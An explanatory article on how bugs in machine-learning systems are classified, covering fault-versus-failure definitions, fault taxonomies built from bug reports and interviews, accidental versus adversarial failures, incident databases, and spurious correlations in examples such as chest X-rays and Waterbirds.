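# Classifying bugs in machine-learning systems: spurious correlation, data corruption, domain shift and model corruption

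## What counts as a bug in a trained model

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples. When it gives wrong answers, practitioners often classify the problem by its source, and four categories are common. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but that the model should not rely on. Data corruption means wrong, damaged or leaked inputs or labels in the training or test data. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution behind the training data and the distribution of the data the model is used on, where a distribution is how often each kind of input and label occurs. Model corruption is damage to the trained model itself or to the computation that runs it.

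Sorting bugs into these four categories requires a definition of a bug in a trained model. Researchers have not agreed on one, partly because of how such models are made.

### How developers make and use a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) worked with a small classifier that sorts photographs into birds and dogs. They started with 10,000 photographs, half of each animal. Each photograph is an input, $x$, paired with its correct answer, the label $y$. They put 8,600 of these pairs into a training set and split the rest evenly between a validation set, which developers consult while they are still making choices, and a test set, which they hold back to estimate how well the finished model will do on new photographs.

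The model is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as confidence that the picture shows a bird. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, they are random, so the model's outputs are useless.

Training needs a measure of how bad the answers are. A loss function supplies it by turning the mismatch between predictions and labels into a single number. One common choice for two categories is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a bird and the model returns 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it returns 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The training program averages such losses over many examples, works out which small change to each weight would lower the average, makes the change, and repeats. For the birds and dogs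 it made 40 passes over the training set. In symbols, training looks for the weights with the smallest loss on the training inputs and labels:

$$\arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$$

After that the weights stay fixed, and prediction is a calculation on a new input:

$$y_{\text{test}} = f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$$

The finished classifier got 94 percent of the 700 test photographs right and about 42 wrong. It is far from clear that any of these mistakes indicates a bug.

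### Fault and failure

In everyday use, "bug" can mean either a fault or a failure, which software engineers distinguish. A fault is a defect in data, code, weights or configuration that can make a system behave wrongly. A failure is wrong behaviour that someone can observe. Strictly, a bug is a fault. Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns the date after a given date, but forgets about leap years. The fault is always in the code, but the failure appears only when somebody asks for the day after 28 February in a leap year. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until it takes effect and active afterwards. They also place an "error" between fault and failure. A fault causes an error in the system's internal state, and that error may or may not reach the outside as a failure.

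*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that terms such as "error" and "fault" lack consistent meanings across standards, and it adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international vocabulary for software engineering. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. The error therefore comes before the fault, whereas Avižienis and colleagues put the fault first.

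In writing about machine learning the trouble extends to "bug" itself. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) first uses the word for a difference between existing and required behaviour, which is a failure, and a few lines later defines it as an imperfection that causes such a difference, which is a fault. A similar slide occurs in a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher on the birds-and-dogs work. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, begins by treating bugs as contamination that causes incorrect predictions, but then gives a formal definition on which a bug occurs whenever

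$$\lVert f_\theta(x_k) - y_k \rVert_p \ge \tau$$

that is, whenever the distance between the prediction for example $k$ and its true label reaches a tolerance $\tau$ that the user picks. If a house is worth 100,000 dollars and the designer can live with being 10,000 out, a prediction of 50,000 is a bug. (Read literally, with $\tau = 0$, which the definition permits, a perfect prediction is one too.) The formula describes a failure and leaves its cause open.

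The distinction between faults and failures matters when classifying bugs by origin, because people see only the failures and must trace them back to the faults that caused them. The number of faults also need not match the number of failures, since one wrong label among thousands may never cause a failure, while one damaged layer of weights can spoil nearly every prediction.

Failures of trained models are also easy to miss. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, according to the textbook chapter *Robust AI*, but a driving system that mistakes a truck for sky keeps running.

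### Correct code, wrong behaviour

In a conventional program, people write the behaviour as code. *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (Stanford DAWN, 2018) uses the term Software 2.0 for systems whose behaviour is determined by weights learned from data. The training code may be correct and the loss may fall as expected, yet the resulting classifier may still label a bird on a lawn as a dog, for a reason that reading the code will not reveal.

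Kästner (2025) raises a deeper difficulty in *Machine Learning in Production* by asking, "Correct with regard to what?" For the date function, a specification fixes the right output for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug, and nobody would accept a function that was right for 99 percent of dates. For a model that detects cancer in medical images, developers have a general aim and examples, but no rule that settles every case. They turn to machine learning because they cannot write such a rule. They expect some wrong predictions from the start, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time might be pretty good.

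One wrong prediction is poor evidence of a fault. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) makes this point about classifiers, because statistical models cannot guarantee perfect accuracy. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) observes that many experts would call misclassification a feature of machine learning as readily as a bug. It adds that a model with 100 percent accuracy usually arouses suspicion, since it has probably fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Kästner recommends dropping the term "model bug" and asking how well a model fits its purpose.

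That advice is sound for failures but less so for faults. The 42 mistakes on birds and dogs may only reflect the difficulty of the task, but a photograph of a spaniel labelled "bird" is a defect in the data whatever the model's accuracy. The contrast with ordinary software is also easy to exaggerate. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) contrast learned models with tax software, where each output is right or wrong, but they concede that most specifications in real projects are informal or partial, and that many are not written down. Engineers can usually produce a specification, though, when they need to assign blame.

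People can sometimes write a partial specification for a trained model. In Kästner's example, a cancer model should give the same answer for an image and a slightly cropped copy of it, $f(x) = f(\text{crop}(x))$. A tester can check this without knowing whether the patient has cancer. Similarly, a model that classifies birds or dogs should give the same answer when only the background changes. A classifier that often breaks this rule has learned something it should not have, however well it scores.

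Someone has to choose the rule for what counts as a bug, and the choice depends on the model's intended use. Stanford DAWN describes a dog-breed classifier whose training set has only five pictures of one breed, one of them with a dark background. Whether that picture is a defect depends on the kind of data the model will be used on.

### Three classes of contamination

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to test whether explanation maps (pictures showing which parts of an input a method rates as important to a prediction) help anyone find bugs, so they needed faults they could plant deliberately. They therefore derived their classes of bug from the pipeline itself, whereas other researchers have derived theirs from collected bug reports. They define a bug as "contamination in the learning and/or prediction pipeline" that causes the model to predict incorrectly or to learn associations that lead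 to errors. This defines a fault, and the last part of the definition includes faults that have not yet caused a failure.

The classes of bugs correspond to parts of the two formulas for training and prediction: the training pairs, the weights and the new input. Each bug is written as the normal formula with part of it replaced.

| Class | Fault | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Data contamination | Spurious correlation | $\arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{spurious}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
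| Data contamination | Wrong labels | $\arg\min_{\theta} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{wrong}}; \theta)$ |
| Model contamination | Re-initialised weights | $f_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(x_{\text{test}})$ |
| Model contamination | Frozen layer | $\arg\min_{\theta_{\text{frozen}}} L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$ |
| Test-time contamination | Input from outside the training distribution | $f_\theta(x_{\text{OOD}})$ |
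| Test-time contamination | Mismatched pre-processing | $f_\theta(x_{\text{PM}})$ |

(For the frozen layer, a layer that accidentally keeps its old weights throughout training, the original prints the symbol for wrong labels, apparently a slip carried over from another row.)

The scheme can be used without a full specification of "bird" because each class of bug has its own standard of comparison. One can check for data corruption by comparing the labels with those an expert would give, for model corruption by comparing the deployed weights with those that training produced, and for domain shift by comparing a new input with the training inputs. Spurious correlation is harder to check because someone must first decide which features the model should not use.

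To create that fault, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird on a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The labels were all still correct, but the background predicted the label perfectly across the whole set, so a network could lower its loss by learning about backgrounds. To check that it had done so, they gave the trained network pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, and it named the animal that went with the background 97 percent of the time. It also scored 97 percent on test pictures that paired animals and backgrounds as in training, against 94 percent for the ordinary classifier on ordinary photographs. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have had no reason to worry, because the fault shows up only when an animal appears on a different background, such as a bird without sky behind it.

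Wrong labels fall in the same class, but anyone can spot the mistake by comparing a single picture with its label, whereas no individual picture of a bird against the sky is wrong. The researchers flipped the labels on 10 percent of the training examples, about 860 pictures, and test accuracy fell to 88 percent. That means roughly 84 errors on 700 test pictures, compared with 42 for the clean classifier, but it isn't possible to tell from these totals which errors the flipped labels caused.

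Model contamination can occur even when the data are clean and training has gone well. Suppose a mistake in the serving code resets the top layer of the birds-and-dogs network to random numbers. The lower layers still respond to feathers and fur, but the top layer, which turns those responses into an answer, has lost its learned connection with the labels, so on average the network does no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues planted this fault in VGG-16, a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and reset its layers one after another from the top down. The word "source" is somewhat loose here. The scheme calls the fault model contamination because the damage is in the weights, but the defect that caused the damage is in the code. Adebayo's thesis later treats ordinary programming errors, such as type mismatches and running out of memory, as a separate category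 with its own tools.

Test-time contamination affects the inputs a model receives in use, while its training data and weights remain intact. For example, a classifier may label a dog as a bird when the dog's breed was absent from the training set. This is mild domain shift, because the right answer, "dog", was still available. In a study with human participants, Adebayo and colleagues used a more severe form. They took a classifier trained on ten dog breeds and gave it images of other breeds, so every answer it could give was wrong. Mismatched pre-processing is also test-time contamination. If developers scale pixel values to between −1 and 1 for training but leave them between 0 and 255 in use, the model receives atypical values even when the photograph is typical.

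### What the scheme leaves out

Adebayo and colleagues state two limits of their scheme. It covers only the standard supervised pipeline, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then predicts. A system that learns by trial and error from rewards, for instance, has no fixed set of labels $Y_{\text{train}}$ to corrupt. They also warn that the scheme might not neatly capture bugs that result from a combination of factors.

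The bird example combines two classes of bug. A classifier trained on birds against the sky may well answer "dog" when shown a bird on a lawn. The training set contained a spurious correlation, so the fault is data contamination. The new picture also differs from everything in the training set, so it is test-time contamination, and the formulas for both classes apply at once. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that an external fault can harm a system only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the harm. On this account, the failure requires both the lawn, which is the external fault, and the learned reliance on sky, which is the vulnerability.

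## Fault classifications drawn from bug reports and interviews

The bird on the lawn falls into two classes at once in the scheme of Adebayo and colleagues. This overlap matters little for their purpose, because planting faults requires only a list of distinct faults. It matters more when people use a scheme to sort and count the failures of real systems and decide what to fix.

### What a classification should do

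A fault classification should put every case in exactly one class. Different people should classify the same case the same way, and the class should help someone decide what to do next. These demands can conflict. A scheme with only two classes, "data" and "everything else", covers every fault, but an engineer learns little from it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list this conflict as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, where they ask whether classes can cover everything without overlapping and still be fine enough to be informative.

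Researchers often measure agreement between people with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two engineers sort 100 faults into "data" and "model", each using the two labels equally often, and agree on 80. Guessing would produce about 50 agreements, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

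*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives a good example of how classifying a fault can help developers choose a fix. It studies agents, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling outside tools. Suppose a call to a tool keeps failing, which looks the same to the user whatever the cause. If the agent ignores the error message and repeats the call, the developers should work on retry limits and recovery. If the agent's request was valid but the tool's owner has changed the interface, they should keep track of interface versions.

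### Five classes and 92 leaves

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) built a classification that other researchers still use as a reference. They hoped it would help developers avoid common mistakes, give testers a checklist, and guide researchers who plant artificial faults. They thought the field was too young for anyone to list the classes in advance, so they used open coding, in which a reader writes a short label for the cause of each problem and the group then gathers similar labels into classes.

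Their written material came from users of TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, three software libraries for building neural networks. Some of it was on GitHub, where developers store code and discuss changes to it. When the researchers checked a random sample of 100 GitHub items that looked like bug fixes, 97 had nothing to do with the use of these libraries, so they kept only items containing at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "tensor". They also used the most viewed questions with an accepted answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They read 582 GitHub items and 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 1,059 in all, of which only 149 described an identifiable fault specific to deep learning.

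They also interviewed 20 people, half of them researchers and half practitioners, for 37 minutes on average. Each interview began with a general question about the problems and bugs the person had faced, then moved to topics such as training data, model structure and hardware. The interviews added 226 relevant faults, bringing the total to 375. The team arranged these in a tree with five top-level classes and 92 leaves, which are the most specific fault types.

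| Top-level class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The type, structure and layers of the network | A network with about twice as many layers as it needs |
| Tensors and inputs | Arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format | Data loaded with its axes in the wrong order |
| Training | Training data, its preparation, and the settings of the training process | Wrong labels, or a badly chosen learning rate |
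| GPU usage | Use of the graphics processors that do the computation | Code that refers to the wrong processor |
| API | Calls to the library's own functions | A missing call, or a call in the wrong place |

These classes follow the work of a developer who is building a model, and they line up only partly with spurious correlation, data corruption, domain shift and model corruption. Wrong labels are data corruption, and here they are one leaf under "Training". But Humbatova and colleagues note that no leaf covers a change to the weights after training, so the birds-and-dogs network with its top layer reset to random numbers has no obvious place. Nor does the top level have a class for inputs that change once the model is in use. (Other researchers have since studied faults in the software that serves language models.)

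The tree sorts faults by root cause, not by effect. An earlier study of 175 TensorFlow bugs had separate classes for badly structured models that give wrong results and those that only run slowly. Humbatova and colleagues map both classes to the same leaves. This is the better choice for tracing a failure back to its fault, since one structural mistake can have either effect.

### What a single source leaves out

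The team worked through the written artefacts in six rounds and met after each one. Their rule was to stop when a round produced no new intermediate class (a branch in the tree). The sixth round added no branches, although it still added 13 leaves. The interviews then added two more branches and 27 more leaves, so 29 percent of the final list came from the interviews.

The stopping rule showed that another batch of the same kind of document was unlikely to need a new branch, but it could not reveal faults that people seldom write about on those sites. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the written artefacts. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in writing, while incorrect use of a library's functions had ten written cases and no interview mentions. Humbatova and colleagues explain the gap by noting that asking a question on Stack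 Overflow does not usually solve a training problem. A stranger can spot a mismatch between two arrays in a few lines of code, but cannot supply more training data. One interviewee, who answers many questions on the site, described its questions and those of colleagues as "two worlds, completely different worlds".

Counts drawn from bug reports are therefore poor evidence of how common a fault is. Someone who read only the written artefacts would conclude that labels are almost never wrong. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they studied failures in agents. Failures of planning, reasoning and knowledge were prominent in 397 records from published research, while most of the problems in 1,196 cases from GitHub involved execution, tools and infrastructure. They warn that this difference may reflect which failures are visible in each source rather than how often each failure occurs.

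To check the finished tree, Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers whether they had encountered each of 15 groups of faults. For 13 of the groups, at least half said they had. Problems with training data were the most common, encountered by 95 percent of the developers, and 78 percent of those who had encountered them said that finding and fixing them took a lot of effort. Missing or wrong layers were the least common, at 24 percent. These answers confirm that the faults are real, but they are weaker evidence that the list is complete. Participants suggested seven additions. The researchers judged three to be ordinary programming errors and one to be an effect of a fault. The other three were already in the tree. The developers' failure to find them there is weak evidence that outsiders may find the scheme hard to use, though the researchers blame the survey's brief descriptions.

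The 2019 classes also miss many faults in newer networks. *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined 555 faults in networks that use attention, a mechanism that current language models depend on to give some parts of their input more weight than others. Only 27.6 percent of the faults fitted the 2019 classes. Another 20.4 percent were ordinary programming errors, and 52 percent fitted no existing classification. The last figure is high partly because the study searched for reports containing words such as "attention" and "transformer".

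Whether a fault fits the 2019 tree also depends on whether a category must help guide the repair or only cover the fault. Jahan and colleagues give the example of a language model that stores intermediate results to save time but fails to update the positions of new words, so its output is wrong without any error message. They accept that this fault belongs under "Model" in the tree, but object that the label does not help a developer find the conflict between the stored results and the word positions. They therefore added seven classes specific to attention. When they checked 384 faults from older kinds of network, none fell into any of the seven.

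*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar method to sort 385 faults in AI agents into 34 types. The 145 practitioners who reviewed the list found it representative but suggested refinements for coordination between agents.

### Disagreement and unclear causes

At least two members of the 2019 team labelled each written artefact independently. If they disagreed, a third person labelled it too, and if that did not settle it, the whole team discussed it. This happened with 111 of the 1,059 artefacts, or 10.5 percent. The figure probably makes the scheme look more reliable than it is. Labellers could see and reuse labels that others had created, and most of the artefacts turned out not to concern a deep-learning fault at all, which may have been easier to agree on than the choice between two similar categories.

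The labellers marked 297 passages in the interview transcripts and gave conflicting labels to only six. But in 196 cases, only one labeller had marked the passage. A moderator kept 146 of these and discarded the rest. The labellers disagreed much more often about whether the speaker had described a fault than about what to call it.

Later studies report agreement between labellers as kappa. Jahan and colleagues reached 0.85 to 0.93, depending on whether they labelled the component, the symptom or the root cause. Li and colleagues reached only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot round, largely because of borderline cases. After calibration, two people working independently reached 0.61 to 0.79. High agreement therefore depends on practice and shared rules as well as on the classes, and an engineer using such a scheme for the first time may agree with others no more than the pilot labellers did.

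Humbatova and colleagues labelled an artefact "unclear" when it concerned a deep-learning problem but the evaluator could not trace its root cause, and they left these cases out of the tree. The choice is reasonable, since a class needs a known cause, but it means that the 92 leaves cover only faults that somebody managed to diagnose, although developers would most like help with the undiagnosed ones.

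Li and colleagues label a failure "mixed" when the agent and its surroundings produce it together. A mixed cause differs from an unclear one because the investigator may know the causes and still be unable to choose one. Another solution is to give each defect one class, so that a failure with several defects can have several classes. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), which examines collections of faults used to test debugging tools, assigns several of the 2019 fault types to one repair if the repair changes several parts of the model. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) counts a composite fault once for each defect in it.

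### A map of debugging research

A shared list of faults also lets people compare what goes wrong with what researchers study. In *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems*, Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) collected 486 papers, kept the 96 that met their criteria, and matched each one to the 2019 fault types it addressed. Of the fault types on their final list, 48 percent were covered by at least one paper and 46.9 percent by none. Researchers had worked on the remaining 5 percent or so, but the 2019 tree didn't include them, so Nguyen and colleagues added them.

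They then weighted the types by how often each appeared in the 2019 material. Fault types that no paper addressed made up 52.6 percent of the GitHub cases and 70.3 percent of the interview mentions. Researchers had concentrated on model structure and given little or no attention to data processing and the use of library functions, though both were frequent complaints.

The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The 2019 material is six years older than the survey, and the higher of the two figures comes from interviews with only 20 people. A neglected fault type may not need a special tool. For example, data of the wrong shape usually stops the program at once, and Nguyen and colleagues say such errors are easy to track, although converting specialised raw data into the right form remains hard. The percentages also depend on where the boundaries between types are drawn. The survey counts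 the original API faults as unaddressed, but one of its added types, "API error", includes incorrect use of a library's functions.

The other additions include low-quality test sets, such as those with duplicated or leaked data, and "trained weights". The survey added trained weights because some tools repair a finished model by adjusting its weights directly. But a fault repaired in the weights may have arisen elsewhere. A network that learned from wrong labels has exactly the weights that training gave it, so the fault arose in the labels, though an engineer might still patch the weights because retraining costs too much. A classification by origin therefore has to distinguish where a fault arose from where someone repairs it.

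### Accident and attack

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, divides failures mainly by whether someone caused them on purpose, a distinction missing from the classes so far. It lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and six unintended ones, in which the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintended failures include domain shift and testing under unrealistic conditions.

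The classification uses "failure" broadly. Its intentional failures include model stealing, in which an attacker sends a model many ordinary queries and builds a copy from the answers. This harms the model's owner, even though the original need not have made any wrong predictions. Researchers copied a credit-risk model this way with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes.

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote the list for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, after noticing that developers and lawyers tended to equate machine-learning failures with familiar software attacks such as data theft. They also recorded whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access. Seven of the 11 do not, because the attacker uses the system much as a customer would, so a password check would not stop them. In response, Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers look for such threats before releasing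 a machine-learning system, and its security staff now have a standard way to classify reported weaknesses.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more detailed classification, limited to attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and they do not claim that their classification is exhaustive. In this scheme, a fault's origin depends on the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who wants wrong predictions can tamper with the training data, the weights or the inputs to the finished model, depending on which of these the attacker controls.

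So one intention can work through several origins. Bad training data, which is a single origin, can also be either deliberate or accidental. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers slipped malicious records into a dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. These records made up 8 percent of the data and changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients. The wrong labels that developers complained about to Humbatova and colleagues were accidental, and arose because labelling data by hand is difficult. Both cases are data corruption, and the engineer has to find the bad examples, correct or remove them, and train again. Prevention differs, because quality checks designed to catch honest mistakes may miss records built to look normal.

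Intent therefore works best as a separate label. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the causes of risks this way, recording intent alongside the entity responsible and the timing.

### Uncertain causes in incident databases

Investigators outside a company usually have much less information than a developer reading a bug report. The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. Most are news stories, and few explain how the system worked. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a set of labels designed for this situation. An annotator labels the system's goal, its methods and the technical causes of the failure, and marks each label "known" or "potential". The annotator also links each label to a passage in the reports and explains the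 choice, so that others can later upgrade or reject it.

In the first 41 incidents, 51.3 percent of the labels were only potential. This figure includes the labels for goals, which are nearly always known. If all the goal labels were certain, about 61 percent of the labels for methods and causes were only potential. Each incident had an average of 3.78 labels for technical causes, but several of these may be rival explanations of one failure, so the number of actual causes may be lower.

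When a report lacks technical detail, annotators look at how others labelled earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. This is sensible, but an early guess about one translation system can become the basis for the same guess about the next. Marking a label "potential" helps only if people who later count the labels keep that mark in their counts.

By 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, of which 188 had cause labels. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* why better reporting would not remove all uncertainty about causes. Companies know more than journalists do, but their logs may be incomplete or lost, and a customer may have altered the system. Saying that an AI system caused a harm also implies that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Some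 incidents involve no technical fault. For example, a program that produces a convincing fake video of a politician may be working as its developers intended.

Official reporting forms differ in how they handle uncertainty about the cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters using the European Commission's form describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in a final report. Under the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reporters state whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can describe failures in the data, the model and the wider system. The OECD answers are easier to compare across incidents, but reporters give them at the outset, when they may know least about the cause.

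## Spurious correlation

In statistics, two quantities are correlated if a change in one tends to come with a change in the other. The correlation is spurious if neither causes the other. It may be an accident of a small sample, or a third quantity may cause both.

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so large tides and bright nights tend to come together. The correlation is spurious because holding back the sea with a barrier would not make the night darker. It is also stable, so a developer who had to estimate moonlight from a tide gauge could do so fairly well and would have no reason to avoid using the correlation.

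Machine-learning researchers also have a practical reason to depart from the statistical definition. The usual test of a cause is to change one thing and see whether the other changes, which nobody can do in a fixed training set. Even definitions that start from causation tend to move away from it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) begins with the statistical meaning, then formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. In the training data, however, such an attribute predicts the label very well, which is why models learn it. The paper's wider discussion makes clear that the term refers to a link that tends to change when the data change.

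### Four standards

To find out what researchers use in place of causation, Bell and Wang searched an index of academic papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and got 713 results. They screened a random 200, kept the 49 relevant ones and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both read and coded these 65 papers independently, then compared their readings and agreed on four standards. With an assistant, they applied these standards to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were usable, and found no need for a fifth standard.

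| Standard | A model should use only correlations that... | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | hold on data it has not met | 126 |
| Relevance | are relevant to the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | do no social or ethical harm | 80 |
| Human-likeness | a person would use for the same task | 53 |

Only 12 papers appealed to causation. Some papers used several standards, and some used none. Bell and Wang don't consider the list complete, and people who already know four categories may be slow to notice a fifth.

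Each of these standards requires human judgement. In ImageNet, many pictures labelled "tench" show an angler holding the fish. The angler counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has a label for the fish and none for the person. To apply generalisability, someone must choose which new data the correlation has to hold on, since no correlation holds everywhere, and Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify this. Human-likeness assumes that we know how people recognise things, and that we want a machine to copy them even when the aim is to outdo them. The "should" in the definition of a spurious correlation as a link that the model should not rely on can therefore be interpreted in at least four ways.

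### Hospitals and metal tokens

A popular example in the literature comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect signs of pneumonia, using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

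A network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new patients from those two sources but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. It also did worse on each of the two training hospitals alone, scoring 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled score was higher because 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were positive, compared with 1.2 percent of those from the NIH. If we draw one positive and one negative X-ray from the pooled images, roughly three times in four the positive comes from Mount Sinai and the negative from the NIH, and a model can rank that pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. A model given only the hospital scored 0.861.

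Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, and that often looks different from site to site. Later accounts, including those by Ye and colleagues and by Bell and Wang, describe the token as something the pneumonia model had learned to use. That may be true, but the evidence is indirect, because the heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals. The pneumonia model could also have used many other signs of where an image came from. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty, so cropping out the token would probably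 have changed little.

An experiment that varied only the disease rate at each hospital gives better evidence about the pneumonia model. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with 5 percent positive overall in each set. When both hospitals had the same rate, AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were positive, but in all four sets with unequal rates, AUC was significantly higher at the original two hospitals than in Indiana.

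The token is clearly a spurious cue by the standard of relevance, because it is not part of a lung. It is also spurious by the standard of human-likeness, because a radiologist would not diagnose pneumonia from a marker. Whether it is spurious by the standard of generalisability depends on where the model will be used, since the cue works for new patients at the two home hospitals but fails in Indiana. The cue could cause harm once doctors act on the scores, because a sick patient could get a low score due to where the X-ray was taken.

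The standards give different results in another case that Zech and colleagues discuss. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a tube. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the air. Because this treatment is common, the correlation may hold across hospitals, and a radiologist who noticed the tube would draw the same conclusion. But patients arriving in an emergency department have no tube yet, so the model could miss the people who need the diagnosis. The correlation can therefore pass on generalisability and human-likeness but fail on harm. Untreated patients could be counted as a new distribution on which the correlation fails, but someone would first have to think of testing on them, probably out of concern about the harm.

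Bell and Wang describe a similar conflict in filters for abusive comments. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so the correlation between mentions of these groups and toxic comments is stable. But a filter that relies on this correlation will also flag harmless posts containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian".

### Is it a defect of the data?

Adebayo and colleagues class spurious correlation as data contamination. Calling it a defect of the data implies that the link is present in the training data, that it fails elsewhere, that the model relies on it, and that the data caused this reliance. Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), is well suited to checking these claims because its makers controlled the correlation. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water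 (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95 percent of each kind appear on the matching background.

| Training pictures | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The table confirms the first claim, since a rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 bird pictures correctly, or 95 percent.

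The second claim is true of the test set by design, because half the birds of each kind appear on the wrong background. This domain shift exposes the model's reliance on the background. For a model in real use, the claim is a prediction about the pictures people will give it. Most photographs of waterbirds may well show water, and a user who submits only such pictures might never see the failure.

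The third claim is harder to prove. After ordinary training, a network got 97.0 percent of test pictures right on average, but only 63.7 percent in the worst of the four groups. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups hardly affect it. This gap does not prove that the network relied on the background, because it had only 56 waterbirds on land to learn from and might do badly on them for lack of examples. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Their network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent. They also trained a network on a version of the data with no mismatched pictures. It scored 38.4 percent on its worst group with the original backgrounds and 94 percent with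 grey ones. Both networks could therefore tell the birds apart well when the background gave no misleading cue.

### Several rules fit the same pictures

The fourth claim, that the data made the network rely on the background, is the weak one. In the version with no mismatched pictures, classifying by the bird and classifying by the background always give the same answer, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. More generally, Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

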